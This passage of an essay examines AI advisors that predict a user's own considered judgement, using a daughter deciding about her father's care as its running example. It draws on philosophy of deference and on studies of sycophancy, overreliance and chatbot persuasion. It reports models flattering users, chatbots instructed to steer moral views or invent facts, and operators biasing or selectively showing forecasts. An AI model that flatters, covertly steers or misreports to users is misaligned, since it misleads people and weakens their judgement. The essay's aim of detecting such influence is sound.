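The flag still raises the chance of a change from 20% to 29%. Whether that justifies a weekend of reflection depends on the stakes. If moving her father and regretting it would be ten times as bad as losing a weekend, reflecting is worth it whenever the chance of a change is above 10%, assuming reflection would catch the mistake. A 29% chance would not justify spending an evening reflecting on which day he goes to his lunch club.

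The daughter shouldn't mark the advisor down merely for disagreeing with her. Elga points out that it would be absurd to conclude that you are a better judge than someone else by counting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. A disagreement is evidence of how accurate the advisor is only if it ends in a considered judgement.

### Should she adopt the view she expects to reach?

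Now suppose that she accepts the forecast. It seems natural to ask why she should wait until Monday, when she could take 45 as her view tonight and get some sleep. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. On Monday she would know everything she knows now and more, and she would judge at least as well.
2. If someone knows everything you know and more, and judges at least as well, you should adopt her opinion once you learn what it is.
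3. The advisor has told her what her Monday opinion would be.

It follows that she should adopt that opinion now. The second premise, applied to one's own future self, comes close to the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If you are certain that tomorrow you will give rain a 25% chance, you should give it 25% today. In general, with t a later time,

P(H | I will give H probability x at time t) = x

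When you are unsure what you will think, the principle implies that your present probability should be the average of the probabilities you might later have, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose the daughter is 70% confident that her father would settle in the home within three months, but thinks she is equally likely to be 80% or 30% confident by Monday. She should then be 55% confident now, the average of the two.

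Early defenders of the principle tried to show that a bookmaker could offer anyone who broke it a set of bets on which they were sure to lose money overall. Van Fraassen (1995) later restated the principle without this argument and extended it to vague opinions, so it can apply to a forecast of "about 45".

Critics mostly attacked the first premise, with cases like Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would drive him mad. Elga discusses several others. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and certain that he can drive well, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Joe had sushi for breakfast and will have forgotten it in a year, but he needn't doubt it today. Someone without a watch is waiting for a train that will come in exactly an hour if it comes at all. After 55 minutes she will be less confident that it is coming, because she can't tell whether the hour is up.

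Elga's answer to Joe's case is that Joe should treat his future self as a guru, believing what that self would believe if he still had today's memories. This suggests that the daughter should write down on Friday how her father sounded on the phone on Thursday night, because she may have half forgotten by Monday, and reread her note before she gives her final score. Bob's case suggests that the builder should postpone the question if her father's calls keep her awake for three nights, because Monday's judgement may then be worse than Friday's.

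Elga also thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely to anyone, even oneself. If a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. The daughter can likewise ignore a forecast that she would score the move at 0 and never speak to her brother again.

The third premise has two further weaknesses. Van Fraassen's principle is about opinions a person will actually hold, while the advisor predicts the opinion she would hold if she went through the procedure. If she adopts 45 tonight and cancels the critic, she will never hold that opinion for the reasons that were supposed to make it better. The principle is also about probabilities, but her score combines her estimate of her father's chances with how much her own evenings matter to her. Her estimate of the risk of a fall will probably be better informed on Monday than tonight, but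 that doesn't show that her priorities on Monday will be better too.

A more modest response is to hold tonight's view less firmly. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish between learning that your judgement is unreliable, which should weaken the beliefs it produced, and learning that it tends to be wrong, which should lead you to suspend them. At 29%, the daughter's first answer is an unreliable guide to her considered judgement, so she should hold it less firmly. At 56%, it is slightly worse than a coin toss, and "I don't know yet" is about the right thing for her to think.

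### Taking moral views from others

Deference means adopting a view because an advisor gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. Most people are comfortable deferring about the weather, but many philosophers find it strange to defer about right and wrong. Sarah McGrath has asked why, because if moral facts exist, some people presumably know them better than others. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who begins to wonder whether she should eat meat and accepts a friend's word that it is wrong. Even if the friend is right, Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out whether to wear leather shoes. Hills thinks Eleanor has a reason to think the matter through herself.

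O'Neill and colleagues apply a similar idea to machines. They cite the philosopher Philip Nickel, who holds that acting morally requires understanding the reasons that justify the act. Suppose Flora's grandmother has cooked her a chicken, and Flora eats it only because an ethics assistant recommended it. She may do the right thing without understanding that it shows respect for her grandmother's effort, and she will be no better at judging a similar situation herself.

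David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the people a mistake would hurt. He imagines that he tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend has judged them correctly from the start. If another war is coming and he trusts his own judgement, he puts others at greater risk of being wronged for the sake of his own moral understanding. The daughter's father could argue similarly, since a bad decision would hurt him and her growth as a moral thinker may not console him much.

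A person who defers to her own predicted view avoids some of the objections to deferring to other people. One objection is that morality has no authorities. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) quotes a textbook by Patrick Hurley, who claims that people dispute politics, morality and religion so much that an authority has no conventional wisdom to depend on. The advisor doesn't need to be a moral authority, because it makes a factual claim about what she would think. Its builder can answer for how often such claims are true, which also helps with O'Neill and colleagues' worry that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its moral testimony as they could a friend.

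Another objection is that the friend may have different values. A system that predicts the person's own judgement only partly avoids this objection. O'Neill and colleagues argue that other people's values always influence such a system, in ways that no user could fully reconstruct. The builder chose how long the briefing was and how the critic behaved, and a different builder's procedure might have led to a different "own view".

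The objection about understanding still applies almost in full. If the daughter copies 45 on Friday, she can tell her father only that a computer predicts she will settle on it, whereas if she reaches it herself on Monday, she can tell him why. She is still somewhat better off than Eleanor, because she would find the missing reasons convincing herself and can get them by spending the weekend on the question.

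On Enoch's argument, her duty to her father gives her a reason to follow the forecast only if her considered judgement is more likely to be right than her first answer. The advisor's accuracy in predicting that judgement can't establish this. It is plausible when her first answer depends on a false belief about night care, but much less clear when she understands the facts and is torn between two loyalties.

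In most cases she can avoid the dispute. The forecast gives her a good reason not to sign on Saturday morning, and she can wait until Monday without deferring to anyone's moral view.

### When the advisor agrees with her

Suppose the advisor raises no flag, and the daughter takes this as confirmation of her 70. At the rates above, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of a change from 20% to about 12%. This justifies some reassurance, but she may feel more relieved than it warrants.

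An advisor that copies first answers is always silent. Its agreement leaves the chance at 20%, however confident the message sounds.

A builder who finds that users dislike flags might make the advisor more reluctant to show them. Suppose it then flags 10% of the cases that will change and 2% of the others, instead of 50% and 10%. A flag would still mean a 56% chance of a change, because the ratio between the two rates is the same. But the absence of a flag would lower the chance only from 20% to 19%. Users who check the flags would find them as accurate as before, although the advisor's agreement would have become almost uninformative. The builder could detect this only by following up people who received no flag.

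Language models tend to agree with people and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

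In one of three experiments on the effects of flattery by chatbots, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

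In the other experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. A machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect of flattery on their judgements. Flattery influenced them more when they saw its source as objective, and an advisor that gives a number with an 80% range is likely to look objective.

These experiments had no neutral condition. The other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so part of the gap may exist because its disapproval made people more contrite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a control group that decided without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI.

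The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings, and brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was weaker when the AI was instructed to flatter more, but even then people's choices ended up no further apart than without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed before or alongside the study, 82% had expected the ordinary AI to drive choices apart. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that people don't always want more flattery.

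Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI helped because its flattery came with information and some neglected considerations. An advisor that says only "you would still score the move at about 70" offers neither. The daughter's guilt and her quarrel with her brother also resemble the conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more than they resemble a stock forecast.

A chatbot can flatter someone without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on them as one instructed to give examples that confirmed their guess. People who were shown random sequences that fitted the true rule saw numbers they didn't expect. If the daughter asks a chatbot whether old men settle in care homes, it could similarly give her five true stories about men who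 did, and she would feel more certain without having learned how often they don't.

The builder can check for copying by making a second forecast without her first answer. If the system still predicts about 70 from her earlier weekends and what she has said about her father, the agreement is stronger evidence. The builder can also change her first answer from 70 to 30 in a test copy and see how far the forecast moves. It should move somewhat, because first answers help predict final ones, but if it drops by the full 40 points, the system is probably copying her answer.

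### Talking the difference through

Most systems let a person accept or reject advice only as a whole, even if she agrees with half of it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built one that discusses the points on which it and the user differ. Users predicted whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme. The user first set a slider for each feature of the application to show how much it affected the chance of admission, for example that the grades raised it by 10 percentage points. The system then showed its own figure for each feature, pointed out the large differences and invited her to debate them.

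It could change its mind too. A language model rated the strength of her argument, S, from 0 to 1. With U as the system's uncertainty on the same scale, its new figure was a weighted average:

new figure = [(1 − U) × the system's figure + S × her figure] / (1 − U + S)

If the system put the effect of the grades at −5 points and she put it at +10, with U at 0.2 and S at 0.6, the new figure would be (0.8 × −5 + 0.6 × 10)/1.4, or about +1.4.

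Ma and colleagues compared this system with ordinary advice plus an explanation and with no AI. The 153 participants each judged four difficult applications, on which the AI was right only about half the time.

| | Discussion | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Decided wrongly when the AI was right | 32% | 29% |
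| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The discussion group was also not significantly more accurate than people working alone, and its members were less satisfied. Still, 43 of the 48 members thought the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions, and 15 noticed that the AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones.

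So discussion protected people from bad advice. The study doesn't show that it would help them use good advice, because people lose very little by ignoring an AI that is right half the time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold with a more accurate system.

Their updating rule would also be risky in the advisor. When the daughter makes a good argument, the advisor should change its forecast only as far as people who argue like that do keep their views. Otherwise, an eloquent daughter could persuade it to raise the forecast from 45 to 65 and then feel reassured that it agrees with her. Eleven of Ma and colleagues' participants similarly thought the AI gave way too much, and one wondered whether it had changed its opinion because of what he said or because someone had programmed it to.

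### A protocol for disagreement

When the daughter rejects the forecast on Friday, the advisor could take these steps:

1. **Ask for her reasons.** It asks why she is at 70 before it defends the 45, and checks whether she knows something it doesn't. If she mentions the nurse, it adds the visit and makes a new forecast.
2. **Show the point of difference.** "You say 70 and I say 45" gives her nothing to examine. The advisor could instead write, "Most of the expected fall comes from people learning about affordable night care. Would that matter to you?" She may reply that her father would never let a stranger stay overnight, which is a much better reply than "nonsense".
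3. **Offer the reflection itself.** She can test the forecast with the briefing, the critic and the hour with her father. If she can't spare three days, she can at least ring the council.
4. **Leave the decision with her.** The advisor doesn't repeat the forecast, demand a better reason before it lets her continue, or tell her brother.
5. **Record the outcome.** With her permission, the builder keeps the forecast, her reply and her final score. If she never goes through the procedure, nobody knows what her considered judgement would have been, and the builder must not count the case as a success or a failure.

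The second step can help the daughter even if she keeps her 70. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe an ethics committee whose software gives a certain weight to the patient's welfare. If the committee decides that welfare should count for more, it has to explain why, and the explanation gives the patient a further reason for the decision. Similarly, the daughter may now be able to tell her father why night care wouldn't be enough.

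One round of discussion is usually enough, and the advisor should stop if the person has no new facts and it has no new questions. Five people in Ma and colleagues' discussion group felt that the AI's prompting reduced their control, and four found the discussion mentally demanding, even though they were only judging strangers' applications.

### Too little time, or nobody to ask

The surgeon has little time at 3 a.m., so he should ask only whether he knows something the system doesn't. If a nurse has just told him that one patient has a fever, he should have the system make a new forecast with that fact or set the old one aside. If he has only a feeling that the other patient deserves the kidney, it may be better to follow the forecast, provided that tests have shown it to be closer to his rested judgements than his own answers at that hour. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that software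 that pooled the verdicts of many committees would probably do better than any one clinician, particularly in urgent cases. Enoch's argument is also strongest here, because the surgeon can't gain the missing understanding before the kidney spoils.

If the care home gives the daughter two hours to decide and she disagrees with the forecast, she has a reason to prefer whichever option she can undo. She might take the room if the contract lets her cancel within a fortnight. If she can't undo either choice, she should answer the question about missing facts and then decide, knowing that her view may change.

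Some people can't respond to a prediction. Suppose the father has had a stroke and can't communicate, and a patient preference predictor estimates from his letters that he would accept the home. He can't say whether his values have changed or whether he would trust the procedure, so his family has to supply what it can. His daughter can point out that he wrote one letter to please his sister, or that he visited a friend in that home in March and came back shaken. She should try to separate what she knows about him from what she wants for him. If the family provided most of the model's information, the model's agreement with them is another kind of copying and shouldn't reassure anyone.

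Where the evidence points both ways, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that software could show which decision follows from which considerations. The family might read that his fear of being alone at night favours the home and his attachment to the house favours staying. They could then choose the option that gives him the best chance of recovering enough to answer. Before then, he may be able to respond without words. If he weeps every time they drive him to the home, they have learned something that a forecast from his old letters could not have included.

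## Watching trust and reliance over time

Suppose the daughter keeps using the advisor after she has decided about her father. Over the next year she asks it whether to sell his house, whether to go back to full-time work and whether to invite her brother for Christmas. In the spring she enters her own answer first and disputes the forecast. By the autumn she types the question, reads the number and acts on it. That may be sensible if the forecasts have been good, but she may also have stopped checking them.

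Reliance is how much a person's decisions depend on the advisor, whether or not that dependence is warranted. It is warranted to the extent that, on similar decisions, the advisor's forecasts have been closer than her own first answers to the judgements people reach after reflection.

### Measuring reliance

On a scale like the daughter's, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

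weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − advice)

If she enters 70, reads 45 and settles on 60, the weight is 10/25, or 0.4. The weight differs from the pull defined earlier, which compares her final score with the score she would have reached unaided. If she would have come down to 60 anyway, the weight is still 0.4 but the pull is zero.

The weight alone doesn't show whether she relies on the advisor too much. A weight of 1 can be warranted if the forecast is well tested, already takes her first answer into account, and leaves out nothing she knows, while a weight of 0.3 can be too much if the system has little information about her.

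For yes-or-no decisions, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the cases in which the person and the system disagree at first, because someone who agreed from the start may not have relied on the system at all. It uses two rates, which also appear in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025):

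relative AI reliance = right advice followed / (right advice followed + right advice rejected)

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

In an invented example, an advisor contradicts someone's first answer on 30 questions and is right on 18 of them. She follows its advice on 15 of the 18 questions where it is right and 9 of the 12 where it is wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 83% and her relative self-reliance is 25%. She follows wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, but someone who saw only that she switched on 24 of the 30 questions might think she had healthy trust in a useful system.

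Researchers can easily compute these rates when they know the correct answers. For the advisor, the correct answer is the daughter's unaided judgement, which nobody can observe once she has seen the forecast. The builder can still compare kinds of decision. Suppose tests that hide the forecasts from her show that they are typically off by 8 points on questions about money and by 25 on family quarrels. If she gives the forecasts the same weight on both, she is relying on them too much for family quarrels, too little for money, or both.

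### Following advice without weighing it

No published long-term study appears to have followed people who receive predictions of their own considered judgement. The evidence comes from studies of general AI advice, where a system recommends its own answer.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports the experiments that bear most directly on deference. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. In the first study, 189 people read short advice for either the selfish or the generous option in six such dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more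 trustworthy.

In the second study, 490 people asked an AI about other problems before it advised them on a dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the AI to give useless advice on the earlier problems, such as buying potted plants and dancing every day to deal with lazy teammates. These participants rated the AI far lower than the others did, but the same advice on the dilemma influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

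The third study tested whether the reasons given with a recommendation change its effect. All 663 participants read a selfish recommendation. One group saw it with sensible reasons, another with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

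The result doesn't quite prove that participants were deferring. The appeal of an extra $100 is obvious, so participants given a bare recommendation may have supplied the reasons themselves. Good reasons might matter more when they are new to the reader, as the council's night carer is to the daughter. But the study gives the builder reason to expect that showing the daughter the considerations behind a forecast won't by itself make her weigh them. The kind of check these participants seem to have made wouldn't catch a plausible mistake.

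AI advice can also make people commit to an answer when they should stay undecided. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people across five experiments were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, participants declined 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but 6% and 3% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

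In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones raised the 10% to 17%. Accuracy fell because of the choice of questions, and newer models that the researchers tried often answered most of them correctly. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more relevant to the advisor, since the daughter may really be torn at the end of her three days. If the advisor's users almost stop reporting that they are undecided, the builder should find out why.

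### When nobody learns that the advice was wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of their answers with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued only for right answers with some students and only for wrong ones with others. In the fifth, it always contradicted the student's original answer. The table shows how often students ended up agreeing with it on that question.

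| Experiment | Did participants learn the correct answers as they went? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation groups | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation groups | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one participants felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The 10-point gap in the last row was not statistically significant, so without feedback the AI's record made no detectable difference.

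Participants in the second experiment followed the consistently wrong AI as often as the consistently right one, but in a survey afterwards they rated the wrong one as making more mistakes. Trust started high instead of building up, and it fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so an honest advisor should mislead people less. But its users are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. If the daughter reads a forecast and signs the papers, she never learns what she would have concluded on Monday. Even if she does reflect, the forecast may have influenced her conclusion, so she gets reliable feedback only if she finishes the procedure before seeing the forecast.

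### Influence that lasts, and influence that fades

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, for instance a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a lower rating if theirs was above the midpoint and a higher one if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and stood at 4.7 about two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was steering them.

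Extreme ratings tend to be followed by milder ones even without persuasion, which would look like successful persuasion in this design. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, but the sample is small. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by choosing at random which way the chatbot argued. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People became more inclined towards the principle their chatbot used, and two weeks later they were still more inclined towards it than at the start. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the standardised gap between the groups had shrunk by about 40% for rules and 25% for consequences.

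A chatbot that recommends nothing can also shift people's priorities, but more briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 people write advice for strangers facing dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to advocate any values or suggest a decision. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, these participants then gave more priority to personal interests relative to social ones. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose priorities had shifted.

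A similar conversation might make the daughter give more weight to her evenings for an hour or two, which matters if she enters her final score straight afterwards. The care-home specification leaves a day between the critic and the final question. This should let such a shift fade, though it wouldn't remove the effect of a critic that pushed her in one direction for an hour.

### Handing over judgements and choices

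In experiments, people use the AI they are given for as long as the task requires. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers. An automated tool assessed whether each conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values.

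Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle and health, topics close to the daughter's questions. Some users kept asking Claude what to write to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent the messages as written. In other conversations, Claude declared people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user valued. A few users later regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and said "it wasn't me".

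The tool analyzed single conversations and could not follow users over time, so it mostly measured the potential for harm. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. A builder who judges the advisor by satisfaction scores could therefore make users' dependence on it worse.

Delegating choices may also narrow them. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (2025), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues had GPT-4o choose for 1,000 people between pairs of Facebook pages that each person already followed. It favoured popular pages. With a profile of the person, it made more distinctive choices, but they covered a narrower range of topics. The baseline was a random pick from each pair, and almost any consistent rule would produce less variety than that. In a second study, with 348 people choosing films, books or podcasts, the personalised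 agent's selections were more distinctive than people's own but less varied than those of an agent that knew nothing about them.

The advisor leaves every choice to the daughter, but it forecasts the judgement she would most probably reach. If she always acts on that forecast, she will act out of character less often than she otherwise would, and over dozens of decisions she could become more like her own average.

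Many people start from the opposite attitude, that no machine could understand their morals. Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, found that people overestimate how unusual their moral profile is. Setionago (2023) reports in *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* that 88% of the 991 participants in two of the studies underestimated how many others shared their profile. In another study, of 446 people, 40% found AI scoring of moral traits unacceptable and 26% acceptable.

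These participants were considering systems that score people's morals and could be used against them, so they had reasons for caution that the daughter lacks. She may still wrongly dismiss a good forecast because she thinks her family is unlike any other. She may also say her family is different but follow the forecast anyway, as the participants who distrusted AI advice did in the laptop study. The builder has to observe what she does with forecasts as well as ask whether she trusts them.

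### Advice about her own view

The daughter may rely on a prediction of her own judgement more than she would on ordinary advice, or less. She knows more about herself than the film participants knew about uniforms, so she can reject a forecast based on a joke she made to her cousin. But she can't find Monday's score by introspection, because she hasn't formed it yet. She can also oppose a system's recommendation to keep her father at home as someone else's opinion. If the system instead predicts that she would recommend this herself, she has no one else's opinion to oppose, and she may take rejecting the prediction as a failure to know her own mind.

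In the experiments described earlier, people who heard predictions about themselves sometimes moved towards the prediction and sometimes away from it. Each experiment lasted one session, so the results can't show which tendency would be stronger after fifty predictions.

### Whose values are they?

Defenders of the advisor can say that it helps a person live by her own values. The daughter's 70 at eleven at night reflects four hours' sleep and a false belief about what carers cost. If she acts on it, her tiredness will have determined the decision. A forecast of what she would think when rested brings the decision closer to what she cares about, without imposing anyone else's morality.

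Critics reply that a person makes a value her own partly by reflecting on it. If she adopts the predicted result without reflecting, she has only a correct description of the values she would hold after reflection. Landes and colleagues list related objections that philosophers make to moral deference in general, including that it limits moral growth and is inauthentic. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for hers risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good.

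The defenders' best answer is that nobody reflects on everything. The daughter already makes most of her choices from habit, old decisions and her friends' opinions, and few people think this makes her less herself. She has perhaps four weekends a year for hard questions, and the advisor can help her choose which ones to think about. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

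The critics' best answer is in the same passage, where Sharma and colleagues make an exception for skills that a person needs to perceive accurately, judge authentically and act on her values. Noticing what matters in a family decision is surely one of those skills. Prediction also raises a difficulty of its own, because the advisor needs people who still reflect, whereas GPS works equally well if everyone forgets how to navigate by the stars. If the daughter stops reflecting, her old weekends become a worse guide to her each year, and after five years the forecast may describe how she used to think.

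This favours using forecasts to decide when to reflect rather than to replace reflection, except when there is no time to reflect. It also makes part of the dispute testable, because a builder can check whether users reflect more or less after a year and whether they can still explain their decisions. Measurement will not settle whether a view counts as a person's own if they would have reached it but didn't.

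### Two standards for acceptable influence

Any useful advisor will influence people, so the builder needs a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using the deliberative polls described earlier as the standard. If talking to an AI changes opinions in the same direction as such a poll does, that is some evidence that the influence is benign. People can accept this standard without agreeing in advance about which opinions are correct.

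Researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. Most discussed policies from a set of 65 that earlier deliberative polls had covered, while a control group talked about travel. For each policy, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the earlier poll. The two were positively associated among people who had discussed the policies, but not in the control group.

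The match was only partial. In the polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations with AI, opinions were slightly more spread out, and the party gap had not detectably changed. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that similar changes in opinion don't imply similar causes. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls, since a model might learn to produce those shifts by the wrong means.

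Another weakness for the advisor is that the comparison uses averages, so an AI could push half its users too far one way and half too far the other and still match the poll. Nor will anyone hold a deliberative poll about the daughter's father. But the builder can make a similar comparison on a small scale, using people who go through the reflection procedure without seeing a forecast. If people who saw a forecast change their scores in a different direction from this group, or for different reasons, the forecast is having an effect that reflection alone doesn't. This standard is only as good as the procedure, including whoever wrote the briefing.

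The other standard is the person's own later judgement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form people's preferences and so can't simply aim to satisfy them. One of their conditions for acceptable influence is that the person endorses, on reflection, the way her values have developed. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 similarly treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach a programmer who just wants working code. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, gained a section in October 2025 that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Both companies revise these documents, and an instruction to a model doesn't show how its users behave.

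Later endorsement can mislead because the advisor may have shaped the person who gives it. If a forecast of 61 helped persuade the daughter to move her father, then six months later she has a strong motive to think well of the decision because she acted on it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it. Teng and colleagues' participants would probably have endorsed their new moral views too, since they seem not to have known that anyone had influenced them. Regret can also mislead. If the father breaks a hip in his first week at the home, his daughter may blame a forecast that was sound.

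The builder can improve the question by having the daughter write down, before she starts, what kinds of influence she would accept, for example reminders of neglected facts but not appeals to guilt. At the later review, she judges what the advisor did by that standard, with the full record of its messages in front of her. The builder can also use the trial that randomly shows people one of two honest forecasts. If the two groups end up with different views and endorse them equally warmly, their endorsement is little evidence of which influence was better.

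Neither standard is enough alone, because an operator could pass the comparison by matching averages or win endorsement by persuading people thoroughly. Doing both would be harder if an outsider held the results from people who saw no forecast.

### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below is a proposal, and its intervals are a matter of judgement.

| When | What the builder does | What it can reveal |
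|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Records her first answers, reasons and final scores on two or three decisions | How she reflects without the advisor |
| One in ten of the decisions she agrees to include | Hides the forecast until she has finished the procedure | Whether forecasts are still accurate and whether her own reflection is changing |
| Once a month | Gives her a practice case, sometimes with a faulty forecast | Whether she notices wrong advice |
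| Every three months | Shows her how often she asked, followed the forecast and skipped the procedure | Habits that she may not have noticed |
| Six months after a major decision | Reviews the decision and the advisor's messages with her | Regret, endorsement and facts that everyone missed |
| Once a year | Gives an outside auditor the forecasts, display records and hidden-forecast results | Steering by the operator |

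The unaided trials give her the clean feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed, and they show whether she is losing the ability to do without the advisor. Suppose her first answers used to differ from her final ones by 14 points and now differ by 22. She may have stopped thinking before she answers, or this year's decisions may be harder. Comparing her with people who don't use the advisor helps distinguish these explanations.

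A false forecast about her father could do real harm, so the builder can use invented families for the wrong-advice checks and tell her at the start that some forecasts will contain mistakes. One forecast might assume that a parent lives alone when the description mentions a sister in the next room. The builder explains the mistake as soon as she has answered. Ten checks can detect only severe over-reliance. Someone who generally accepts 30% of faulty forecasts would accept seven or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, but five or more about 15% of the time. She will probably also be more alert during the checks than at eleven at night, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

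The advisor should stop showing her forecasts, at least for a while, if any of these happens:

- She can no longer give reasons for important decisions except that the advisor predicted them.
- She keeps skipping the procedure on decisions that she could have taken time over.
- She becomes distressed when she has to decide without a forecast, or asks for one during a mental health crisis.
- In the hidden-forecast trials, the advisor does no better than copying people's first answers.
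- The forecasts lean towards the interests of whoever runs the system.

Her own complaints are unlikely to reveal the last of these, because people often don't notice persuasion. Suppose the operator has a commercial agreement with a chain of care homes. In the hidden-forecast trials, an unbiased system's forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low. If forecasts for 100 people considering that chain are 6 points too favourable on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of 1.5 points. Chance would hardly ever produce an average error four times that size. The auditor can also enter the same family's details twice, changing only the name of the home, to see whether the forecast changes.

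An operator can steer people even with accurate forecasts by showing only those that favour a move. The auditor therefore needs a record of every forecast the system made, including the ones it never showed, and should compare how often it showed forecasts that favoured a move with how often it showed the others. The auditor also needs records of the questions, the briefing and the critic, because any of them could influence the daughter without changing the forecast. If the operator refuses to hand over these records, she should stop using the forecasts and take her weekend with a briefing and a critic chosen by someone else.
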